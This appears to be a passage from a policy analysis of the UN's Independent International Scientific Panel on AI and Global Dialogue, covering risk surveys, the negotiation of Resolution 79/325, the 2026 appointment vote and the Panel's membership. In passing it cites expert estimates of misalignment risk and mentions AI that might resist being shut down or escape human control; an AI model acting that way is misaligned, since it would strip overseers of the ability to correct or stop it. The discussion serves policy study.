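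Assuming no additional safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. They put dangerous capabilities at 21.5% and weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. Their estimate for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with those of its designers or users, was about 17%, and the estimate fell to 9% with pragmatic safeguards.

False information, weapons and the concentration of power were among the five most severe risks in this ranking, and respondents to the UN's Pulse Check had also put similar harms near the top. False information had a higher average severity than misalignment but a lower chance of catastrophe, 12.8% against about 17%. The Pulse Check's averages cannot show this kind of difference. A government would start with false information if it wanted to reduce typical harm, but with misalignment if it wanted to avoid the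 worst outcomes.

These probabilities are probably too high to take literally. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. The definition of catastrophe also matters a lot, because it includes a $100 billion loss, which is far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity.

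None of the Pulse Check's 14 items mentioned human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 AI researchers who answered a question about it in a 2023 survey gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. That question had no deadline, so the answers do not contradict the Pulse Check. The Pulse Check's closest item, on autonomous actions, covered anything from a deceptive chatbot to a complete loss of control, so respondents may have had quite different things in mind. Similarly, the 72% who worried about malicious use by non-state actors could have been thinking of fraud or an engineered pandemic.

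A different set of invitees might have ranked autonomous actions higher, although the small effect of technical expertise suggests that adding more engineers alone would not have done so. Some of the invitees' names came from the expert sessions, none of which was explicitly about advanced AI. The envoy's office did not publish the number of invitations, so the response rate is unknown. For its later survey on AI's opportunities, it invited over 1,000 people and 121 replied.

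IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031* describes another UN survey, which asked more than 1,100 people in 136 countries which global risks were most important and which ones international institutions were least prepared for. The second question would have been useful in the Pulse Check, because several agencies may already be working on a harm that worries everyone.

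However, the Pulse Check is the better source on regional differences. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 79% of the experts whose region is known were from Europe or North America, three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. Governments can learn a good deal about severity from the study's estimates, but almost nothing about whether African experts would agree.

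## How governments turned the proposals into a panel and a dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, member states promised to create the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, two of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations. The wording appears in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, a page by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. The panel would have "balanced geographic representation" and assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities, while the dialogue would involve governments and other interested parties. In the same part of the Compact, member states also promised to help developing countries build, use and govern AI, and to promote "robust human oversight" of AI systems. Human oversight is relevant to loss of control, but the phrase covers every kind of AI system, including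 one that only sorts welfare claims.

The Compact did not settle who would choose the experts, how often the dialogue would meet or what it would produce. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on these questions, which ran from January to August 2025. At the end of them the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote. By then, governments had kept both bodies but loosened or removed several of the duties that the Advisory Body had proposed:

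| Advisory Body's proposal, 2024 | Resolution 79/325, 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel with an annual report | 40 experts with an annual report | Kept |
| Quarterly digests on AI and the Sustainable Development Goals | Thematic briefs on subjects the Panel chooses | Loosened |
| Dialogue twice a year | Dialogue once a year, for up to two days | Weakened |
| Voluntary sharing of serious incidents at the dialogue | Sharing of "best practices and lessons learned" | Weakened |
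| Human rights at the centre of all AI governance | Human rights as one of the Dialogue's seven topics | Weakened |
| Red lines and a treaty on autonomous weapons | No military AI | Dropped |

Governments also dropped two proposed tasks that mattered for catastrophic risk from frontier AI. In the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (February 2025), Costa Rica and Spain had described a panel that would assess AI's capabilities and offer "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". Neither task is in the resolution, which asks the Panel to synthesise and analyse existing research. The UN's *FAQ* still calls the Panel an "early-warning system". The Panel can pass on warnings that other researchers have published, but it has no mandate to test models itself, and published research is often months or years behind the technology.

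The looser rule on briefs partly makes up for this, because Panel members can pick a subject without asking any government. They did so in September 2026 for their brief on loss of control.

### What the two bodies may discuss

Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI, and governments tightened this limit in stages. The draft of 4 June 2025 noted only that the Compact itself concerned the non-military domain. By 24 June, negotiators had written that the resolution "does not touch" military AI, and by 17 July they had extended the limit to all activities of both bodies.

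There is a practical case for keeping the Panel out of military matters. States discuss autonomous weapons in other UN talks, and few would welcome a new group of experts examining their armed forces. If the Panel had tried to do so, it might have lost the support of the big military powers before its first report.

But the limit excludes the harm that experts from outside WEOG had rated highest in the Advisory Body's survey, states' use of AI in armed conflict. A further problem, raised in Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), is that many AI systems are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military purposes. A model that finds security flaws in software is useful to both a criminal gang and an army. The Panel can study what the gang might do with it, but a catastrophe that began with the army's use of it would seem to be outside the Panel's remit.

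The Panel's reports must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members can write that nobody has a reliable way to control certain AI agents, but not that governments should ban those agents. At a briefing in June 2026, the Group of 77 asked whether the first report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations" (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Bengio answered that the Panel does not make recommendations, because doing so would quickly politicise it and make it hard to stick to the facts. His co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, told the delegates that policy was "your job".

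This rule probably weakens the Panel less than one might think. If 40 experts report that people cannot reliably stop a certain kind of system, governments can see their options without a recommendation. But the rule does make it easier for them to do nothing, because no one can accuse them of rejecting the Panel's advice.

The Dialogue is constrained differently, because governments made development its purpose. In the draft of May 2025, the Sustainable Development Goals were one item in a list of tasks. From June, the whole Dialogue was to discuss AI governance "with a view to" helping AI contribute to those goals and closing digital divides. Human rights and "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI are topics within that purpose. A government that wants to discuss loss of control can raise it under safety or human oversight, but a government that would prefer not to discuss it can reply that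 the meeting is about development.

The Group of 77 had wanted the same focus for both bodies, but the Panel's mandate covers "opportunities, risks and impacts" without ranking them. Governments instead added a paragraph stressing that the Panel's work would help improve capacity-building. At the June 2026 briefing, India argued that risks should not become the Panel's "sole focus" and that the Panel should pay equal attention to how developing countries can benefit from AI. The resolution supports India's first point by including opportunities as well as risks, but does not specify how the Panel should divide its time.

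### Who would control the Panel

In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), delivered at the opening consultation on 17 January, the bloc started with the digital divide and asked for a dialogue with a "strong intergovernmental foundation". Under the G77's more detailed statement of February 2025, government representatives would sit in a plenary and elect a bureau to lead the Panel, while independent scientists would do the research in working groups, much as in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The Panel could also commission studies where evidence was missing, particularly on developing countries. The bloc suggested five themes for the Panel under opportunities but only one, "potential risks of emerging systems", under risks.

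The Group of 77 had a clear interest in this design. Most of its members have few AI scientists and no leading AI company, but in a plenary each would have a seat and together they would have a large majority. In a March 2025 statement, the group "strongly" rejected a separate selection committee, which it considered unnecessary if states elected the leadership.

Richer countries, by contrast, "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence", according to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The UN's record shows that the European Union said on the day of adoption that it had consistently prioritised the Panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to more than governments. This position was principled, but it also suited countries whose universities and companies already strongly influence AI research. Both sides agreed that the Panel needed protection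 from big technology companies.

The drafts, whose dates are given in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*, moved between these positions. *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, by CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy, describes a two-tier panel in which 20 experts would control the reports and 40 others would contribute to them. The May version was closer to what the Group of 77 wanted. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, it included a "Plenary on AI" where member states would discuss the Panel's work twice a year. Negotiators had removed the plenary by June.

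| Text, 2025 | Who would choose the Panel's members | What the Dialogue would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | A selection committee, after open nominations | Non-binding outputs |
| 19 March | The Secretary-General (20 experts) and the Assembly (40 advisers) | Co-chairs' summary |
| 15 May | A committee of 20, half elected by states and half appointed by the Secretary-General | Summary, plus a declaration for the Assembly to adopt when the Dialogue met in New York |
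| 4 June | The Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Summary, plus a chapter on AI in the 2027 review of the Compact |
| 24 June | The same, with at most two members per nationality | Summary, plus a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| 17 July | The same, but with at most two members per affiliation instead | Summary, plus a declaration negotiated by governments |
| 26 August (adopted) | The same, with both limits | Summary, plus consultations in 2027 on "common understandings" |

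The June draft drew wide criticism. Global Partners Digital called it "a clear regression" because it gave states more control over appointments and reduced other groups' role in the Dialogue. The Group of 77 and China also said they could not support it, but they wanted a stronger role for governments and more help with developing countries' own AI policies.

The Group of 77 did not get the plenary, commissioned studies or fellowships it had asked for. It did get a development purpose for the Dialogue, a co-chair from a developing country for each body, and up to two sessions a year at which the Panel's co-chairs listen to governments. In its August 2025 statement, the group joined the consensus but warned others not to mistake its flexibility for a willingness to compromise on capacity-building.

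The form of the Dialogue's outcome became much weaker in the last weeks. In July, governments were going to hold "negotiations" on a "declaration". In August, this became "consultations" on "common understandings", which will feed into the Compact's review in 2027. A declaration would not have been binding, but critics could have quoted it against a government that ignored it. But the two co-chairs can include in their summary disputed points that negotiators would tend to delete. Global Partners Digital had advised against outcomes that only states negotiate.

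### Credibility against legitimacy

The dispute over the plenary was about a problem facing any scientific body whose audience is governments. Oweke argues that governments accept an institution as politically legitimate when it responds to their priorities and represents countries like theirs. Its science is credible when experts are free to publish evidence that governments dislike. Legitimacy and credibility can conflict. When officials approve a report line by line, their minister cannot easily dismiss it, but the process also gives those officials a chance to remove its most important line.

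The Group of 77 asked for a balance of "political legitimacy and scientific credibility" in March 2025. In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) similarly described the design problem as one of balancing rigour and legitimacy.

European governments used the word "legitimacy" differently. When the Assembly appointed the Panel in February 2026, the EU said that excellence and independence would be "essential to its legitimacy", and the United Kingdom said much the same. On this view, governments will trust the Panel because no government controls it, so independence and legitimacy hardly conflict. That seems plausible for countries with a strong scientific presence on the Panel, but less so for the rest. The Panel has 40 members, so at least 153 member states have no national on it, and their governments have no formal say in which questions it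 studies.

Some measures help with both. Members from many regions make the Panel more representative, and they may also know of evidence that researchers in rich countries would miss. Clear and public working methods would also help with both, but the resolution does not contain any. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text "out of political expediency". In the climate panel, member states set the rules for conflicts of interest and for preparing reports, whereas the AI Panel has to write its own.

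The UK therefore asked the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish these procedures. The Panel settled at least one such question when it met in Madrid in April 2026. Bengio told the Assembly that no member can veto the majority's view, and that anyone who disagrees with a report can have this stated at the end.

### Choosing the 40 members

Candidates applied as individuals between 25 September and 31 October 2025, sending a form and a short CV in English. In the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*, the Secretary-General asked for expertise in fields including AI safety, online harms, agriculture, ethics and international law. People with experience of any of the three priorities could therefore apply, but the position is unpaid, which makes it easier to take for those whose employers support it.

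More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. AP (2026) reports that three bodies reviewed the applications: the ITU, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Guterres then recommended 40 candidates based on expertise, a mix of disciplines, and geographical and gender balance. In its FAQ, the UN lists these criteria but does not explain how the reviewers used them to narrow 2,600 candidates to 40.

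The resolution bars UN employees from the Panel and allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The nationality limit prevents the United States or China from dominating the Panel. The affiliation limit does the same for any one company or university, but not for an industry, since 20 AI companies could in theory fill all the seats with two employees each.

Guterres also had to give "due consideration" to nominations from member states. The June drafts extended this to "other nominations". Negotiators deleted the whole phrase in July and restored it in August for states alone, which was a partial win for the Group of 77. Candidates do not need a nomination to be appointed, nor does having one guarantee appointment, and the resolution does not say how much weight a nomination should have.

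The rules on conflicts of interest became stricter. In early June, negotiators only encouraged candidates to disclose their interests. In the final text, the UN General Assembly requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members to keep their disclosures up to date.

The rules on conflicts of interest still have big gaps. Members do not have to make their disclosures public, and the resolution does not say when someone with a conflict should stay out of a discussion. Governments were stricter about donors, whose contributions to the Panel must be public. In *EU Statement* (2026), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU asked how the Panel deals with conflicts in practice, given that many members have ties to technology companies or national research institutes. Ressa replied that the Panel has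 continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can see its documents or attend its meetings. These safeguards could work well, but outsiders cannot verify that they do.

The March draft named the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the ITU and UNESCO as sources of support for the Panel. According to Oweke, governments did not want to give the Office this job, so they referred instead to the expertise of the whole UN system. But the Office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO, which is close to what the March draft proposed. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work.

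### The American objection and the vote of February 2026

In August 2025, the United States chose not to call for a vote on the resolution about the Panel. At the same meeting, it called for one on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

The United States was much more hostile a month later. On 24 September, the day before the UN launched the Dialogue and opened applications for the Panel, Michael Kratsios spoke for the White House at the Security Council. He said the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, as Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reported. In another statement that year, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and said AI governance must respect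 national sovereignty.

*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the Trump administration sees governance by an international body as an obstacle to innovation. The Biden administration, by contrast, had supported the Bletchley declaration and the Assembly's first AI resolution.

On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 names. Its representative, Lauren Lovelace, said the Panel went far beyond the UN's mandate and competence, as AP reported, and urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Lovelace also objected to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members, and warned that authoritarian regimes might influence international bodies in order to spread their model of surveillance.

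The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Because 72 states did not vote, the 117 in favour made up about 61% of the membership.

Supporters answered the American argument about sovereignty. Spain's representative, who also spoke for Costa Rica, said that AI creates an interdependence that "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself", according to the UN. The Group of 77 supported the list and regretted that anyone had called a vote. In its February 2026 statement, the group also said that the Panel's advice should help developing countries achieve "technological autonomy".

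The American objection is wrong about the Panel's powers, since the Panel cannot regulate anyone and its reports may not recommend policy. The objection is stronger as a prediction, because some supporters clearly hope that the Panel and the Dialogue will lead to something more powerful. Spain spoke of "governance frameworks", and the Group of 77 has repeatedly called for "comprehensive international frameworks". American companies would bear much of the burden of any resulting rules, and the United States would have one vote out of 193, so someone who expects the UN to make bad rules has a reason to object early.

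The complaint about transparency also has some merit, because the UN has explained little about the last stage of the selection. The independent appointment committee proposed in the May draft might have addressed it. The worry about authoritarian influence is less convincing under the final design, because governments cannot edit the Panel's findings and China, like the United States, has only two nationals among its members.

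Ukraine had a narrower objection, to Andrei Neznamov, the expert nominated by Russia. Its representative said that he had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not vote against him without voting against the other 39 candidates.

China used the meeting to ask the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". It had negotiated alongside the Group of 77, so its demands are hard to separate from the bloc's, but CSIS describes China's support for international bodies on AI as broadly consistent over several years. This position has few drawbacks for China because the Panel cannot inspect Chinese laboratories or discuss China's armed forces, and supporting poorer countries' demands earns it goodwill at the UN.

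The United States lost the vote but gave up very little, because the Panel has no power over it. The Panel may have more to lose from American opposition, since it depends partly on voluntary contributions and American companies hold much of the information it needs about the most capable models.

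## Which outside experts shaped the two bodies

No outside expert served on both bodies. Only Amandeep Gill, a UN official, links them. He was a member of the Advisory Body while his office ran its secretariat, and he now coordinates the Panel's secretariat. The other 78 members each had a chance to influence a text, but membership alone does not show that any of them did.

### Sector, region and discipline

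The counts below use the posts and nationalities listed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) and *Panel Members*. Each member counts once, under their main job when appointed and the UN regional group of their nationality.

| | Advisory Body (39) | Panel (40) |
|---|---|---|
| **Sector** | | |
| Universities and research institutes | 15 | 29 |
| Governments, parliaments and courts | 9 | 0 |
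| Companies | 6 | 7 |
| Non-profits, foundations and news media | 6 | 2 |
| Other or unclear | 3 | 2 |
| **Region** | | |
| Western European and Others Group | 14 | 15 |
| Asia-Pacific | 11 | 10 |
| Africa | 6 | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 3 |
| No nationality given | 1 | 0 |

Some members are hard to classify. On the Advisory Body, Gill worked for the UN, Ran Balicer worked for an Israeli health provider, and Rahaf Harfoush was an independent anthropologist and author. On the Panel, the UN's short biographies of Carlos Coello Coello and Haitao Song list no employer. Others fit two rows, such as Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, who sat in Saudi Arabia's Shura Council and taught computer science. Reclassifying these members would change the totals by only one or two.

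The biggest change is that nobody on the Panel holds government office as their main job, whereas the Advisory Body included a minister from the United Arab Emirates and Singapore's chief AI officer. Some Panel members do have official roles, however. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Andrei Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission.

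The members' disciplines changed almost as much. About 20 of the Advisory Body's members came from outside science, engineering and medicine. Five of the Panel's members did: a journalist, a philosopher, an economist, a scholar of children's digital lives and a specialist in AI governance. These figures are approximate because some members, such as Singapore's He Ruimin, have degrees in both engineering and economics, but reclassifying a few of them would not remove the difference.

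The difference in expertise partly reflects the two bodies' jobs. The Advisory Body had to design institutions, while the Panel has to assess research. Still, at least seven members of the Advisory Body had legal training, and the Panel's biographies mention no lawyers. Computer scientists are well qualified to judge whether a model resists being shut down, but less qualified to judge whether a surveillance system violates a human rights treaty.

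The regional balance hardly changed, but nationality is a poor guide to where members work. Four of the Panel's eight African members have their main posts at universities in Europe or North America. Ten Panel members work for American universities or American-owned companies, though only two are listed as American. The limit of two members per nationality therefore restricts a country's representation much more than that of its institutions.

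ELLIS (2026), a European machine learning research network, lists four Panel members among its researchers: Anna Korhonen, Bernhard Schölkopf, Mennatallah El-Assady and Piotr Sankowski. Two Advisory Body members, Andreas Krause and Petri Myllymäki, were also ELLIS fellows. ETH Zurich and Princeton each have two professors on the Panel, the most the rules allow.

### The Advisory Body: rights scholars, risk specialists and executives

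Guterres chose the Advisory Body from over 2,000 nominations. Its best-known scholars of ethics and rights had quite different specialities, according to the biographies in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*:

- Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian cognitive scientist then at the Mozilla Foundation, audits the huge datasets that companies use to train AI models.
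- Alondra Nelson, an American social scientist, ran the White House science office under President Biden and led work on its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights".
- Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, led the guidance on AI and children by UNICEF, the UN children's agency.
- Marietje Schaake spent ten years in the European Parliament before moving to Stanford University. She was one of the Advisory Body's two rapporteurs, along with Ian Bremmer.
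- Nighat Dad runs the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, which works on online speech, privacy and gender-based violence. She also campaigns for people outside rich countries to have a real say over new technology, so her work belongs to the development framing as much as to present harms.

Jaan Tallinn was the expert most closely associated with extreme risk. He is an Estonian engineer who helped build Skype and co-founded the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. He funds organisations working on catastrophic risks, and is also an investor and a former director of the AI company DeepMind.

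Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is harder to place in one camp. He founded a Center for Long-term AI, but leads a network on AI for the Sustainable Development Goals and another on arms control. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term.

Three members held senior posts at companies developing or selling the most capable models. James Manyika, a Zimbabwean roboticist and senior vice president at Google, co-chaired the body with Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for AI. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer, in charge of research, products and safety. She announced her departure within a week of the final report. Natasha Crampton, a lawyer from New Zealand, was Microsoft's first chief responsible AI officer.

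### The Panel: co-chairs, specialists and company researchers

The 40 members of the Panel elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, won the 2018 Turing Award for his part in developing the methods behind modern AI. He is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025 to build safer AI systems. Ressa co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler and shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize for defending press freedom.

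Several other members study how AI affects particular groups. Sonia Livingstone, of the London School of Economics, is an authority on children's rights online. Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher at the University of Vienna, writes about the ethics of AI. Vukosi Marivate of South Africa co-founded Masakhane, a community that develops language technology for African languages. Leslie Teo leads work on an open-source language model for Southeast Asia. Qinghua Lu, an Australian researcher, contributes to national and international work on AI safety.

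The four members whom Oweke counted as employees of big American technology companies appear to be Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Neznamov works for the Russian bank Sberbank, Awa Bousso Dramé runs a firm called CoastGIS, and Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing. At least four more founded or co-founded a company or are founding partners in one. The best known is Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud.

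At least 11 of the Panel's 40 members have some company tie, but the ties vary a lot. Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya that works with governments and non-profits, while Savarese is chief scientist of a company that sells AI agents. The Advisory Body's company members were generally more senior. Manyika, a Google executive, co-chaired it, and Murati helped run OpenAI. The Panel's company members are mostly researchers, and none is from OpenAI or Anthropic.

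Companies also have access to the UN outside these lists. Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported in July 2026 that the ITU was setting up an AI for Good Global Commission, led jointly by Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda. Its members include the chief executive of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic. The commission is separate from the Panel and the Dialogue, but a company that wants to be heard at the UN may find it more useful than having one researcher on a panel of 40.

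### What members have said about catastrophe

This section relies only on public statements to identify members' views on catastrophic risk, because a person's field of work does not show how likely they think a catastrophe is. At least four members of the Advisory Body had signed the 2023 Center for AI Safety statement on extinction: Tallinn, Zeng, Manyika and Murati. Two of the four were company executives, so the industry members and the members worried about extinction overlapped.

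Bengio signed it too. In a statement released with the Panel's first report, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he said science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", either by itself or through malicious users. He did not say how probable such harm was. At a press conference on 1 July, he brought up predictions that AI might soon take over AI research and called himself "agnostic" about them, according to a United Nations transcript.

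Classifying Ressa by her career would miss one of the risks she raised at the same event. She described disinformation as the subject of her whole career, but one of her three headlines from the report was that "control is not guaranteed", and she said no expert could promise that the most advanced systems would follow instructions.

Ressa is the only other Panel member whose public view is clear enough to code. The remaining 38 members of the Panel and 35 of the Advisory Body are uncoded. Their UN biographies may mention "alignment" (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or "responsible AI", but these are research topics. Global Issues' *Putting humans at the centre* (2026) quotes El-Assady saying the Panel wants humans to be "central to decision-making", which is compatible with almost any view of catastrophic risk. No biography expresses doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe.

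The rights scholars in particular should not be counted as doubters of catastrophic risk. Nelson and Schaake were both senior advisers to the January 2025 International AI Safety Report, which is about the risks of advanced AI. Dignum has criticised how much attention the Panel gives to catastrophic risk, but she is objecting to how it set its priorities. She could believe the risk is real and still want the Panel to explain why it put that risk first.

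### Bengio's other report

Bengio co-chairs the Panel and also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 30 governments, the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated the report's advisory panel, and a separate group of researchers wrote the report.

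Both reports summarise existing research and leave recommendations to others. The safety report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. The Panel also has to cover benefits and effects on development, and it reports to a forum of all 193 member states. Bengio is the sole chair of the safety report, but he co-chairs the Panel with Ressa, and its members can outvote him.

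They have no formal link, but quite a few people have worked on both. The January 2025 edition lists at least four people besides Bengio who later joined the Panel: Hoda Heidari was one of the writers, Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee. It also lists six members of the Advisory Body, including Zeng and Gill, who represented the UN.

This affects how much weight a government should give to their agreement. If two unconnected groups of scientists both find that nobody can reliably control highly autonomous AI, the second finding adds a good deal of confidence. It adds less when the groups share a chair and several members and read much the same studies. The Panel's agreement still adds some confidence, because most of its members had no part in the earlier report.

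Finlay (2026) wants these efforts to become more coherent, as she writes in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. She heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include companies and civil society groups, and co-led the session on safe AI at the first Dialogue. She thinks the British-funded report, a Singaporean list of research priorities and a forthcoming safety report from the global South have developed largely in isolation, and that the Dialogue could connect them. It would be fairly natural for the safety report to examine frontier risks in depth while the Panel considers them alongside inequality and human rights, but no UN text assigns those roles.

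### Tracing members' ideas into the texts

The co-chairs' influence on the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is clearest in two phrases, "evidence dilemma" and "shared reality". The evidence dilemma, in which proof of a danger may come too late to act on, was already a central idea in the January 2025 safety report. Ressa has argued for a decade that without facts there can be no truth, without truth no trust, and without these no shared reality or democracy. The Panel titled one section of its report "Artificial intelligence can erode the shared reality".

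These phrases show that the co-chairs influenced the language. It is much less clear whether they changed the conclusions, since other members may already have held the same views and elected Bengio and Ressa for that reason.

Dignum and four colleagues, writing in Tech Policy Press, suspect that some of the Panel's most prominent members had a larger influence on its report. They argue that the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, gives the harms of existing systems "much thinner treatment", and so mirrors those members' research agendas. They object that the Panel never explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the emphasis comes from the evidence or from the membership. They do not question the members' integrity.

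This is a good argument for publishing the method, but the resemblance alone is weak evidence. The technology changed a lot between 2024 and 2026, so a panel with different co-chairs might also have written more about control than the Advisory Body did.

Another critique, Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the Panel's description of AI as systems that "learn from experience represented by data" as a step towards treating machines like people. It notes that Bengio's campaigning on existential risk emphasises AI that acts in ways its designers did not anticipate. The connection to Bengio seems weak here, because machine learning researchers have described their field as learning from experience for decades, and the Panel is full of them.

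Ressa's account of the drafting suggests that the co-chairs had limited room to shape the report. She said the members wrote it in about a month and a half and had to negotiate hardest over the most contested findings. When 40 scientists have to agree, she said, "you build toward the center", so she called the result "the minimum we all agree on". A co-chair has an interest in presenting a report as common ground. Even if Ressa is right, the choice of subjects can matter more than the wording of any finding.

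Ressa also credited other members. She said that Teo, an economist, went through much of the economic material with the co-chairs, that members who work on health and agriculture raised those subjects very early, and that women scientists on the Panel worked on the section on human rights and democracy. She thought that section made the report's strongest claim about the direction of policy, which is that governments should regulate how platforms and AI systems are designed to persuade people instead of policing individual posts. Her remarks are better evidence of influence than a biography, although they come from one person's memory at a press conference.

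Bremmer, an American political scientist and one of the Advisory Body's two rapporteurs, is the best candidate for an outside expert who shaped that body. In August 2023, two months before he joined, he and the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* that proposed a scientific body for AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and a board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system. The Advisory Body later recommended a scientific panel, citing the climate panel as a precedent, and praised the Financial Stability Board as a model for monitoring severe risks.

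No public record shows who first suggested the climate panel as a model in the Advisory Body's meetings. The order of events suggests that the rapporteur may have influenced the choice, and a rapporteur has more say over a text than most members. But the climate panel was an obvious model, and several others had already proposed it for AI.

Other matches are weaker still, because each has at least one other plausible source:

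| Member | Earlier work | Similar passage in the report | Another possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jimena Viveros, Advisory Body | Doctoral research on AI and autonomous weapons | Call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 | Guterres had called for one by the same date in 2023 |
| Virginia Dignum, Advisory Body | UNICEF's guidance on AI and children | Child impact assessments | Consultation session on children, April 2024 |
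| Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, Advisory Body | Oversaw the purchase of Senegal's supercomputer | Shared computing power for poorer countries | Developing countries' own demands |
| Sonia Livingstone, Panel | Research on generative AI and children's rights | Findings on children | UNICEF's guidance, which the Panel also cites |

In these four cases, membership and a matching interest are the only evidence of influence. The same is true of Birhane, Nelson and Dad, whose concerns about discrimination and rights appear throughout the 2024 report but were already common in UN texts.

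Tallinn's case is more informative because his side lost the main argument. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, wants an international agency for AI, and the Advisory Body decided not to recommend one. He may have influenced the passages on uncontrollable systems, or the footnote about a possible ban on them, but Zeng, Murati, Manyika or someone with no recorded statements on the subject could equally have asked for these passages.

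In deciding against an agency, the Advisory Body pointed to the practical difficulty of building large international institutions, and said its calculation would change if the risks became more acute. That could explain the decision without any pressure from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose executives took part and which such an agency would have inspected. OpenAI's leaders had written publicly in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. The executives might still have argued against an agency in private.

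The Panel also drew on research by some of these experts. Its nearly 400 references include a paper on AI assistants that Manyika co-wrote, an index of AI governance by Zeng's team and two papers with Schaake as an author. These citations don't show whether the two groups were in contact.

Experts who belonged to neither body tried to influence the Panel's design. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that the Panel publish its annual report in time for the Dialogue and issue special reports on urgent topics. The Panel did both in 2026. But the timing followed from the UN's first draft, which, as the paper acknowledged, already required the Panel to present its findings to the Dialogue. The paper also proposed that an advisory council review the report, but governments dropped the council.

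Neither report names anyone who disagreed with a finding, though dissents would be the most direct evidence of what individual members wanted. Each report says only that no member has to endorse every point. Dignum and her colleagues consider this a failure by the Panel, which has a mandate to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. They write that disagreement is to be expected among 40 people from different disciplines, and that the Panel should have set out the competing views. The lack of named dissents could mean that everyone was content, or that disputed passages were removed before publication.

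### Secretariats

The two bodies' disclaimers both say "unilateral", presumably a mistake for "unanimous". In 2024 the members of the Advisory Body affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the report, and the members of the Panel used the same phrase two years later. Since no outside expert served on both bodies, someone must have copied the earlier text, most likely in the secretariat, which Gill's office coordinated both times.

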